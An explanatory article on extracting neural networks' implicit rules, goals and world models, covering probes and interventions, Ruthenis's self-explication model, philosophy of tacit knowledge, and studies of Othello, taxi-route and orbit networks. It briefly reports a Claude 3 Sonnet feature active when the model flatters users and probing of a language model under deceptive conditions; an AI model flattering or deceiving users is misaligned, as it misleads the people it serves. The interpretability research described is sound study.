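# Extracting a neural network's implicit rules and goals into an explicit world-model language

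## What would be extracted, and by whom

A trained neural network acts as if it followed rules and pursued goals, although nobody wrote them down and they need not be stated anywhere in the network. Extraction means expressing such a rule or goal explicitly, as a sentence, diagram or piece of code that a person or a planning program can read, test, edit and combine with others. Most of this work belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what networks learn and why they behave as they do. A smaller and more speculative literature is about whether a capable system could extract its own rules and goals.

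Suppose a creature is resting at night in an unfamiliar part of a forest when something crunches nearby. It becomes alert, looks towards the noise and gets ready to fight, without knowing why. This tendency is procedural knowledge, meaning that it exists only as a disposition to act, and the rest of the creature's mind cannot access it as content. Someone who watches the creature for long enough can put the tendency into words: "at night in the forest, be on guard when you hear this". That sentence is a behavioural rule, a statement of the form "in situations of kind S, do A". It is also called a contextual behaviour because it applies only in some situations. Being on guard tends to prevent predators from taking the creature by surprise. This outcome is the contextual goal, even if the creature has never thought about predators.

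The example illustrates a model from Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022), an essay on how an agent might come to understand its own habits. To follow the model, readers need some background on what a network contains and how investigators examine it.

### What training leaves behind

A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by connection strengths, adds up the results and passes a new number on. The connection strengths, called weights, stay fixed after training. The numbers the units compute, called activations, change with each input.

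Training sets the weights. The developers choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text, and start from random weights. A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to match. It repeats this step a very large number of times. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how models learn, but not what they learn.

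The usual error measure depends only on the network's outputs, so two sets of weights that give the same outputs receive the same score, even if a person could follow only one of them. By contrast, MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, worked from written rules and could display the rule it had just applied. A network trained by gradient descent has no such rule to display unless one happens to form.

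Developers can train a model to be easier to interpret, but this can make it less capable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each unit kept only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a string of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the researchers could isolate a small group of connections that carried out a recognisable procedure. At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero made the model easier to interpret but less capable. Increasing the model's size reduced this trade-off. The sparse models were far smaller than the leading models of the time, and much of their computation remained unexplained.

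### Probes and interventions

To find out what a network's activations contain, investigators often start with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict one chosen property from those activations. In its simplest form, it computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations at one layer, W and b are numbers fitted on labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. In the forest example, a probe might predict from the creature's brain activity whether a predator is near. If it predicts well on new cases, the brain activity contains that information in some form.

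High accuracy can still be misleading, because a flexible probe may compute the property from other signals or fit accidental patterns in the examples. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much better it does on the real ones. Even if a probe passes this check, the network may never use the information.

An intervention addresses this last point. The investigator changes an activation or a weight and observes the effect on behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe several methods. One removes the direction w that a probe has found by replacing h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, so that this probe's output no longer depends on the input. Another adds a multiple of some direction to h to see whether the behaviour shifts. A third, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another.

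*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) shows in a small experiment how far the two kinds of evidence can diverge. Huang and Chang trained an image network to count black shapes, from one to ten, until it made no errors on its training or test images. The network keeps a separate set of activations for each patch of the image, and a summary set from which it produces its answer. They took an image with two objects and a copy with one object deleted, and patched activations between the network's runs on the two images, layer by layer.

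In the middle layers, Huang and Chang copied the patch of an object that was present in both images. This changed the answer from one to two, although probes could recover the count from such patches only poorly. In the final layers, probes read the count from the object patches with more than 90% accuracy, but copying those patches no longer changed the answer. Probes could read the count from the summary activations about equally well from the middle layers onwards, but these activations affected the answer only in the last layers. Huang and Chang found the general pattern in 20 image pairs. Their network and images are artificial, so the size of the mismatch may not carry over to other systems. Still, one clear case is enough to show that how well probes can read information does not establish whether the network uses it.

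*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar result in a language model that judged factual statements under truthful and deceptive conditions. It ranked the model's internal features by how heavily a probe relied on them, and again by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Many of the features that mattered to the probe appeared to be readouts rather than drivers of behaviour, though a smaller set influenced both the probe and the model's choice.

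Interventions also have limits. If removing information doesn't change the behaviour, the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. If pushing activations in some direction does change the behaviour, that direction has an influence, but how it works may remain unclear. For extraction, the difference between detecting information and showing that it affects behaviour matters most with goals. A probe that detects an outcome in the activations may have found only a prediction of what will happen. An investigator can call that state a goal representation only after changing it and seeing the behaviour turn towards a different outcome.

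### Ruthenis's model of a system that reads its own habits

Outsiders use probes and interventions to study a network. *Value Formation* instead considers an agent that extracts its own implicit rules and goals. The paper builds this case from a few components.

The environment is a causal graph, a network of variables ("nodes") that influence one another. The agent observes some nodes, acts by setting the values of others, and receives a reward that depends on yet others. A selection process shapes the agent. This could be gradient descent or biological evolution, as long as it is greedy, meaning that it makes only small changes, each of which must improve performance immediately.

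In this scenario, the agent already has its own world model, a causal graph it uses to infer things it cannot observe directly. The model works at several levels, so "atom" and "spider" can both be nodes in it.

The agent also has a collection of heuristics. Each is a function h: Mₛ → Aₛ that uses what the agent has inferred about one part of the world model, Mₛ, to recommend actions from some set Aₛ. The creature's alarm at crunching noises is one example. Together the heuristics perform much better than chance, but the environment is too varied for fixed responses to suffice, so the selection process builds a general-purpose search. The search takes the world model and a problem specification, which is a list of nodes with desired values, and returns the actions that should bring those nodes as close to those values as possible. It plans inside the world model, so the quality of the model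 limits the quality of its plans.

Ruthenis argues that if training made the search optimize directly for reward, the information in the heuristics would be lost. Each heuristic reflects a correlation of the form "this action in this situation goes with higher reward", and the world model contains none of these correlations. A search that ignored the heuristics would plan with much less information and perform worse, and a greedy training process doesn't make changes that lower performance.

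The search therefore needs the heuristics, but it cannot read them. According to Ruthenis, only two parts of the agent have a consistent format. One is the world model, because pooling information improves prediction (the presence of a cat, for instance, bears on the presence of a mouse). The other is a shared channel that carries how strongly each heuristic favours its action, which the agent needs to settle conflicts. Nothing pushes the heuristics' internals towards a common format, so at this stage the search receives something like hunches, which favour an action without giving the reason for it.

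Ruthenis describes two ways training could close this gap. It could make the heuristics legible, which would take many small steps for each one, or it could make the search better at working out how the rest of the agent operates. Ruthenis considers the second plausibly faster, since the search is already a general problem-solver. The search could record when a heuristic fires, which others fire with it or against it, and what happens when the agent acts on it. It could also run imagined situations through the world model and note the response, which is much quicker than waiting for those situations to occur.

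This search would yield two kinds of statement. A contextual behaviour links a part of the world model to a set of actions. A contextual goal, as Ruthenis simplifies it, pairs a node with the value that the heuristic tends to bring it towards. For the forest creature, the node might be "a predator reaches me unnoticed" and the value "false". The search writes both kinds of statement into the world model, where they are available for planning like any other concept.

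The goal recovered this way may differ from the one training selected for. A heuristic for chess may exist because winning earned reward, but its workings refer only to the board, so "win at chess" describes it better than "obtain reward". Ruthenis also expects heuristics to have short descriptions, because he thinks each probably centres on some natural category of things. This rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that the structure of the world makes certain concepts more natural than others and that different minds will tend to converge on them. He further argues that the search would merge the contextual goals into a single goal, but this claim is more contested.

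All of this is a conceptual proposal, not an experimental finding. *Value Formation* lists claims it has not proved, including that "heuristic" is a meaningful unit, that world models become unified, and that heuristics are under no pressure to become intelligible. A commenter on the essay disputes the last of these. The commenter argues that an agent that learns to predict its own future internal states would be trained to anticipate its habits, such as stopping to stare at the donuts when it had planned to leave the shop. Ruthenis answers that such predictions come from observing the heuristics from outside and leave their workings as opaque as before. That seems right, but it also weakens the model, because if ordinary prediction already gives the agent a usable description of its habits, it has less need for a special tendency to reverse-engineer them. The central claim also depends on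 a comparison of costs that is not based on measurement.

The benefits of translation are easier to accept than the prediction that it will happen. A creature with only the tendency can use it only when the noise occurs or when it imagines the scene vividly enough to set off the alarm. A creature that has the rule in words can plan to camp away from a waterfall because it knows it will need to hear. It can warn its young before they face the danger themselves. It can also look for parallels outside the forest, such as an office dispute in which small signs come before an attack. Knowing the goal also suggests precautions that the original habit never included, such as paying attention to strange smells or to grass that moves silently. A general instruction to trust one's instincts, by contrast, is explicit and often useful, but it doesn't specify what the instincts respond to.

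### Self-explication and outside extraction

In self-explication, a system translates its own procedural knowledge, as in Ruthenis's model. Researchers who apply probes, interventions or other methods to a network are outside investigators. With full access, they can record every weight and activation and repeat any experiment, but they start without knowing what the numbers mean, and the network may use concepts for which people have no word. The system already has a vocabulary to translate into, its own world model, but Ruthenis notes that the search has no direct access to the truth about the heuristics and may be mistaken, and that some nodes of the world model may correspond to nothing real.

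Some researchers suspect that language models have an advantage in interpreting themselves. Under this privileged access hypothesis, a model with the right prompting or training can report on internal states that an outsider could not reliably infer from its behaviour. Barez and colleagues review results for and against the hypothesis and conclude that such access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

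Success at self-explication would also not automatically help anyone else. Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda* (2025) calls human world models "autosymbolic", meaning that the mind containing them can read them as symbols. Neural networks may contain equally orderly structures, but people don't know how to read them. The agenda therefore proposes to avoid deciphering them by constructing a new world model in a language that people can read from the start.

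### Rules, goals and facts

Whoever does the extracting has to decide what to look for. The forest example contains a rule (be on guard at this noise), a goal (avoid being surprised) and facts that both rely on, such as that large animals make noise on dry leaves and that some of them hunt at night. Extracting one does not provide the others. In a forest without predators, the facts no longer hold but the noise still causes alarm, and only a creature that knows what the alarm is for can safely ignore it. An investigator who has recovered only the rule can predict the alarm in both forests but cannot tell in which one it is useful.

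The three may also differ in how hard they are to extract. Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, advises outside investigators to begin with the facts. Many parts of an agent have to draw on its world model, so the model's contents should share a format, and an investigator who worked out that format could read all of them. Heuristics, by contrast, would have to be deciphered one at a time. If the agent had already studied itself, its world model would also contain an explanation of how the rest of its mind works, although Ruthenis warns that a system so advanced may not be safe to examine.

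The argument depends on the world model being a single, consistent store, and *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* concedes that the evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment on language models of that period, researchers edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then answered questions about the tower accordingly, but did not mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that a unified store exists but has not been found, or that it forms only in more capable systems. If a network instead keeps what it has learned about Rome in several places and formats, investigators will have to recover its facts piece by piece, as they would its rules, and the world model will be no easier to extract.

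## What makes knowledge explicit

The forest creature's habit is implicit, and the sentence that describes it is explicit. In people, we usually draw this distinction by asking whether they can put what they know into words. This test doesn't work well for neural networks, because a network may use information about a chess position throughout its computation without being able to report it. A language model may also output a rule that has no influence on what it does, and experiments on self-report have measured this kind of mismatch. Philosophers have proposed other tests, based on what a system can do with its knowledge, what causes its behavior, and how easily it can access the information.

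### Knowing how and knowing that

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked what he called the intellectualist view, that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers some truths about how to perform it. Suppose a clever chess player teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent may accept and recite them all but still play badly, because he fails to notice which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is an ability and does not consist in knowing any set of facts. He also rejected the compromise that a skilled but untaught player knows the maxims "implicitly", because it does not explain how someone could know them and still play badly.

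In 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived intellectualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out a simple version of the view, on which knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of moving, that it is a way to swim. One objection is that an instructor can point at a swimmer and correctly tell a beginner "that is a way you could swim", and the beginner may believe it and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists often answer that the beginner knows the right fact but does not grasp it practically, under what they call a "practical mode of presentation". Critics find this notion obscure, or suspect that it is just the ability under another name.

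Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the notion of a practical grasp precise by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular machine can execute. Someone who grasps swimming practically represents it as a combination of movements they can already make. This helps explain why an extracted rule may be true and still useless to the system that receives it. A chess program can use the rule "Control the centre" if it has a routine for scoring control of the centre, but not if it can only list legal moves.

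### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett reported a designer's criticism of a rival chess program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program was equivalent to the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks where the information could be in such a case, and describes several programs that would behave this way. One considers its pieces in order of value and turns to the queen only if no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Its scoring rewards aggressive moves, which suits the middle of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program finds no acceptable move for the lesser pieces and turns to the queen too soon. Another program uses poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents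 exploit until only the queen can protect the knights. Cummins remarks that bringing the queen out early is then really the opponent's goal. An investigator who studied the program without its opponents would find nothing in it about bringing out the queen.

A third program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that even this program believes it should do so. It executes the instruction the way a rubber band executes "if pulled, stretch". The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it can use them as premises in reasoning and, if it can learn, revise them in light of evidence, but it can do neither with the instruction. The program file may be on a disk, but it is data for the interpreter, the software that runs the program, not for the chess system. A neural network's weights seem to be in a similar position, because the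 hardware reads them but the network's own computations usually can't access them as content.

All three programs fit the same behavioural rule, but to fix them a programmer would have to change the scoring in one, improve the tactics in another and delete a line in the third. Someone who knew only the designer's sentence could predict the queen's early moves but wouldn't know how to correct them.

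Cummins also describes two ways of knowing about a faulty appliance. An expert may have the rule "if it doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". A novice may have only the fact "if it isn't plugged in, it won't start", and must work out what to do. The expert is faster, and the two will make different mistakes. Cummins therefore argues that they know different things, rather than the same thing in two formats. The novice's fact also has uses that the expert's rule lacks, such as unplugging a machine to keep it off. Translating a rule into a statement about the world may require information that the rule never contained.

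### Tacit knowledge and common causes

Some of the rules a system executes seem closer to knowledge than others. Martin Davies, developing an idea of Gareth Evans, proposed a criterion for tacit knowledge. Roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single underlying state causes all the performances that fit the rule. Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which form a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned the meaning of each sentence separately. Another has a state for each word, which helps the speaker understand the ten sentences containing that word. Both understand the same language, but if the second speaker loses the state for one name, ten sentences become unintelligible at once.

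The same criterion separates a lookup table from a calculator. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries, and a misprint in one entry leaves the others correct. A calculator might instead add digit by digit, with one circuit that carries from the units to the tens. A fault in this circuit would make 4,500 of the same sums wrong. The calculator has tacit knowledge of the carrying rule and the table does not, although they give identical answers.

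Davies's criterion suits neural networks because investigators can test it by disabling one component and seeing which behaviours change together. But a positive result would not make the rule explicit. The calculator, for example, cannot use its carrying rule to work out that a shopkeeper has forgotten to carry.

### The regress argument

If executed rules are so hard to use for anything else, it may seem best to turn them all into statements. Ryle's best-known argument implies that no system could do this completely. Applied to extraction, it runs as follows:

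1. A stated rule has no effect until something applies it, which includes recognising that the present case falls under it.
2. A system can apply a rule well or badly, so applying a rule takes procedural knowledge.
3. Suppose that all of a system's procedural knowledge consisted of stated rules that it consults.
4. To apply one rule, the system would then have to consult another rule about how to apply it, and a further rule about how to apply that one, without end.
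5. No system can consult an endless series of rules before it acts.
6. Systems do act, so the supposition is false. Some procedural knowledge must work without the system consulting a statement of it.

The argument has a forerunner in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), which Ryle retells with a pupil in place of the tortoise. The pupil understands an argument's premises and conclusion but doesn't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. The pupil accepts this too and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Adding another statement of the same kind doesn't help, because the pupil lacks the ability to infer one statement from others.

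Most intellectualist replies attack the second premise. Stanley and Williamson argue that only intentional actions require knowledge of how to perform them. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses such knowledge, unlike a clumsy person who trips. Carl Ginet pointed out that when people leave a room, they use their knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, but they don't formulate that knowledge to themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, intellectualists can then treat the use of a known fact as something like a reflex, which stops the regress.

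These replies may well save the claim that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, but not the supposition in step 3, because a reflex that puts a fact to use works without consulting a further statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle* also objects that appealing to practical modes of presentation leaves open whether the agent entertains the content "under the correct mode". Steiner (2005) notes in *Mental Explicitness* that even Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, strong defenders of the view that thinking operates on explicit mental symbols, let the chain of rules end in hardwired processes because of Carroll's regress.

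The regress shows that a system cannot run on descriptions alone, but an outside investigator may still be able to describe any of its rules. Ryle accepted that logicians can extract the common pattern of many good inferences and write it down as a formula. He also held that one can always, in principle, explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. An investigator's description does not have to include the ability to apply it, because the reader supplies that ability.

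The regress also does not require any particular rule to stay implicit. An interpreter executes a program by following its own rules, and engineers can write those rules down for another machine to follow, but something at the lowest level must still do the executing. Similarly, the agent in Ruthenis's model could write descriptions of all its heuristics, and even of its own search, into its world model, but it would still need the search itself to use them.

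Even if a network's behaviour can be described, the description might be too long for anyone to use. The behaviour might also fit several incompatible rules equally well, a problem Saul Kripke raised about rule-following in general.

### Logging a system's thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers (2025) proposes that investigators extract a system's propositional attitudes. These are states such as beliefs and desires, each of which is an attitude (such as believing or wanting) to a proposition (such as "it is raining"). Chalmers argues that investigators need both parts. If they find only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, they don't know whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They also need to identify the attitude, because a system that represents members of some group being refused loans may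 believe that this happens or may have it as a goal.

Chalmers's main challenge to the field is "thought logging", building a second system that records an AI system's attitudes over time. A short log for a chess program might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A complete log is probably impossible, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A log could instead cover only the most significant attitudes, or only those active at the time. In a neural network, active attitudes would be in the activations and stored ones in the weights. A fuller log would also record the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms behind it.

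To fill in such a log, investigators need a basis for assigning content to an internal state. Chalmers groups the main philosophical theories around two principles. The first bases content on the information a state carries about the world, which probes measure. The second bases it on how the system uses the state, which interventions test. The first principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The second works better for these concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. Many theorists therefore combine the two.

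The existing methods that Chalmers reviews recover only parts of a log. Each probe usually covers a single proposition, so investigators cannot use probes to discover a thought that nobody anticipated. Probes also apply mainly to states that resemble beliefs, and it is unclear how to extend them to goals. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to re-express activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large stock. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, but a list of active concepts does not show how they combine into propositions. Feng and colleagues made some progress on this in 2024 with probes that detect names and countries and identify which belong together, as in "Greg lives in Italy", but their method covers only a small range of statements fixed in advance.

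Some features may not stand for concepts. Researchers at Anthropic found one in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a system can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a disposition to flatter rather than a thought about flattery.

Chalmers also considers the objection that AI systems may have no beliefs, if beliefs require a mind. He responds by defining "generalized" attitudes that don't require one. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. Content may also depend on a system's surroundings. Many philosophers hold that a thought is about water only if the thinker has the right causal connection to water, which an investigator could not establish from the computation alone. The log could include facts about the environment, or use a more neutral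 description such as "the clear liquid around here".

These answers are reasonable, but a log of attitudes would leave out much procedural knowledge. For the chess programs Cummins describes, it could list every position considered and every move chosen but omit a tendency to bring the queen out early. A reader would have to notice that tendency by comparing many games, or find it in the record of mechanisms.

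### Explanations inside a network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue more broadly that neural networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour, which investigators can extract. This claim also covers rules that a network merely executes. A network that does well on new cases must have picked up some regularity in its training data. Regularities allow shorter descriptions, as when an equation and a starting position replace a long list of a pendulum's positions. On this view, the steps the network takes from input to output explain why it gave that output.

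This means an extraction can be right or wrong. An account of a network is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is "explanatorily faithful" over a set of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values sᵢ it predicts at each layer i closely match the network's actual activations xᵢ. The table of sums reproduces the calculator's outputs perfectly, but it fails this stricter standard because nothing in it corresponds to the carrying step.

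The claim that the explanations are in the network adds little, because every computing device goes through some steps to reach its output, even if it only looks up an entry. It matters more whether people can follow those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume that humans can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present this as a conjecture, argue that their field cannot succeed without it, and accept that some networks may have memorised answers or may rely on faulty heuristics.

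### Explicitness as a matter of degree

An explanation that takes a person years to extract from a network is hardly explicit. David Kirsh proposed in 1990 that explicitness depends on how quickly a system can retrieve and use the information. The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" stand for the same number, but most readers have to calculate before they can use the phrase. Someone who has memorised the powers of five does not, so explicitness also depends on the reader. Andy Clark added another factor, how many different ways the system can use the information.

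Steiner objects that this confuses what is present in a system with what the system can access. Part of the visual system may represent an edge distinctly even though no other process can use the result. The proposal also counts unused knowledge in connection weights as explicit if the system can easily retrieve it. Steiner instead considers a content explicit at a given moment if a distinct physical structure has the function of carrying it at that moment.

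That may be the better definition for a theory of how brains store information. For extraction, however, access matters more, because we translate a rule or goal to make it available for planning, checking and communication. A suitable working test is therefore to count content as explicit to the extent that many different processes can read it, combine it with other content and act on it. By this test, the Eiffel Tower's new location was only partly explicit in the edited language model, since the model's answers to questions about Rome did not reflect it.

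To apply the test, we must also specify whose processes we mean. Once the designer had put the rival program's habit into words, the habit was explicit for any opponent, who could plan to chase the queen. It was still implicit for the program itself, which could not read the sentence and use it to hold its queen back.

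## World models and the languages a translation could use

The designer's remark about the rival chess program used words such as "queen" and "early", which refer to the state of a game. Every translated rule needs such a vocabulary. If a network already represents the things these words refer to, an investigator can connect the rule to the network's activations. Otherwise, the rule may still describe the network's behaviour, but nothing inside the network corresponds to the rule's terms.

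Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents (2026)* lists predictive models, video generators and learned simulators among its meanings. For extraction, the main distinction is between representing the current state of the environment and representing how actions change it. A taxi driver may know which corner the taxi is on without knowing where a left turn leads. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis draws a related distinction between a store of concepts and a "simulation engine" that runs imagined scenarios, and expects the store to be easier to read.

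### A definition of state

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, define only the representation of state. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. The network that controls it has a world model if a simple function can read a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, from its activations. This reading must match the description that someone would get from the room itself:

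g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the state of the room, α is the camera, f₁ is the part of the network up to some layer, g is the simple function (often a linear probe) and φ is the simplification of the room into a floor plan. In real networks the two sides match only approximately. Both g and φ have to be simple, because a complicated g could compute the robot's position by itself.

Some trivial cases still fit this definition, so Li and colleagues add further conditions. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the same description from the input. For instance, counts of which words occur near each other contain rough information about geography, so a map found in a language model's activations may have come almost ready-made from the training data. A world model is "emergent" only if no equally simple function can read the description from the output. This rules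 out, for example, a representation of mood in a network trained to report the mood of a text, because the task itself requires that representation.

A world model is "causal" if changing it changes the output in the corresponding way. Li and colleagues cite a network from 2017 that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews and had a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network generated positive text when researchers fixed this unit at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero. A world model may also be "local", meaning it works only for some inputs. Li and colleagues suspect that a local model is the most investigators can hope for in general-purpose systems.

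Good performance alone does not satisfy the definition. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up move sequences in a table, but Li and colleagues would not say it had a model of the game.

### The Othello network

The best-known example is from 2022, when Kenneth Li and others trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap. The network learned to predict the next move from the names of the squares played so far, without being shown a board or the rules. Probes could still recover the contents of the board from its activations. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe decoded a different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board.

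This result fits the conditions well. Discs change colour repeatedly, so no simple function of the move list gives the board. The board can't be worked out from the output either, because many different boards allow the same moves. The interventions provide evidence that the network uses its representation of the board. However, later investigators found that the network also relies on brittle heuristics, so this representation explains only part of its behaviour.

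The investigators' choice of vocabulary also mattered. In 2023 Neel Nanda and others found that linear probes worked much better when the labels marked each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one description into the other, but an investigator who tried only black and white might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board.

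### Good routes from an incoherent map

Even when a probe can read the state, the network may not treat it consistently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies this with taxi routes in Manhattan. It represents the street network as a finite automaton, which is a list of states, the steps allowed from each one, and the state each step leads to. Each state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

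Checking whether the network's next move is legal can be far too easy a test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that chose columns at random, without tracking the board, would suggest a legal move in more than 99% of states. The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both ("compression"). If they lead to different states, it should identify continuations that are legal after only one of them ("distinction").

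The researchers trained networks on directions through a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new start-destination pairs. Nearly all its next turns were legal, and a probe recovered its current intersection 91% of the time. Yet it scored only 0.10 out of 1 on compression and found only 20% of the continuations that should distinguish different states.

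To see whether this mattered, Vafa and colleagues introduced detours, replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones that always left a valid route to the destination. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With a 10% chance it fell to 8%, and with a 50% chance the network produced no valid routes.

Another network, trained on random walks through the city, did much better. Its routes were valid 97% of the time when the chance of a detour was 50%, and 74% of the time when the chance was 75%. It also scored almost perfectly on distinction, but only 0.50 on compression. To draw a map from its routes, the researchers had to add streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct routes with random errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not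 just random.

The compression and distinction scores count a turn as allowed if the network gives it a probability above 1%, so some of the incoherence involves turns the network would rarely take. The detour results are stronger evidence because the network always proposed its most likely turn in those tests. They also show that coherence varies by degree and depends on the training data. The same was true of two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on artificially generated games. Older tests rated them similarly, but only the second did well on compression and distinction. Vafa explains in Neuroscience News' *Can Language Models Really Understand?* that random players make bad moves that champions avoid, which exposes a network to more of what the rules allow.

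### Orbits without gravity

In a follow-up study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what networks carry over to new tasks. They trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force as proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them.

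The network predicted the forces poorly. The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different, nonsensical laws, including one that made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

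The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network had little opportunity to infer that mass, while the comparison model received it directly. But this difference cannot explain why three of the five laws left out distance.

Vafa and colleagues also ran tests on Othello. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks further on a few examples, and checked whether move sequences leading to the same board received the same label. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.703 on this measure if it had first learned to predict Othello moves, and 0.708 if it had not. When they instead trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but still had the correct set of legal moves. The networks had often recovered only as much of the board as they needed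 to predict the next move.

This does not contradict the probing results, because a network's activations may contain the board even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning something new. After a successful probe, investigators can use the board to describe how the network chooses moves, but they cannot assume that the same description will fit what the network does on another task.

### What broad competence guarantees

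The taxi and orbit networks were good at narrow tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must encode an accurate model of how its actions change the environment. The proof includes a method for recovering this model from the agent's choices.

Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely a stiff door is to open when a robot pushes it. The investigator gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

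1. Flash a light first, then push the door on 100 separate occasions and have it open at most k times.
2. Beep first, then push the door on 100 separate occasions and have it open more than k times.

The robot's first action shows which outcome it treats as more likely. A competent robot beeps when k is small and flashes the light when k is large. If it switches at k = 30, it is acting as if the door typically opens about 30 times in 100, so the probability it relies on is about 0.30. (The published algorithm subtracts half a step and gives 0.295.) The investigator can repeat this for every state, action and outcome without ever having the robot push the door.

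The agent does not have to be perfect. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, then

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Here n is the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle. In the door example, 100 pushes give n = 201, with one step for the first action and two for each push. The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one, so δ = 0.1 means that it succeeds at least 90% as often. With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.048. Raising δ to 0.5 increases this bound only to 0.065, and using 10,000 pushes at the same δ lowers it to 0.0065. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore encode an accurate model even if it often fails. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover accurately. If the door opens once in a thousand pushes, the bound for 100 pushes and δ = 0.1 is about 0.003, three times the probability.

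The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must also observe the full state and choose its actions without randomness. It must stay within the failure rate for every goal of up to n steps, although the proof uses only a small set of these goals. Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not encode any such model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and to environments they can only partly observe. For agents that choose randomly, the proof requires δ to be below 0.5.

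Richens and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their method in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. As they increased the agents' training experience from 500 to 10,000 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from about 0.16 to 0.03. The error fell even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from choices alone, but it doesn't show that networks without a built-in model develop one.

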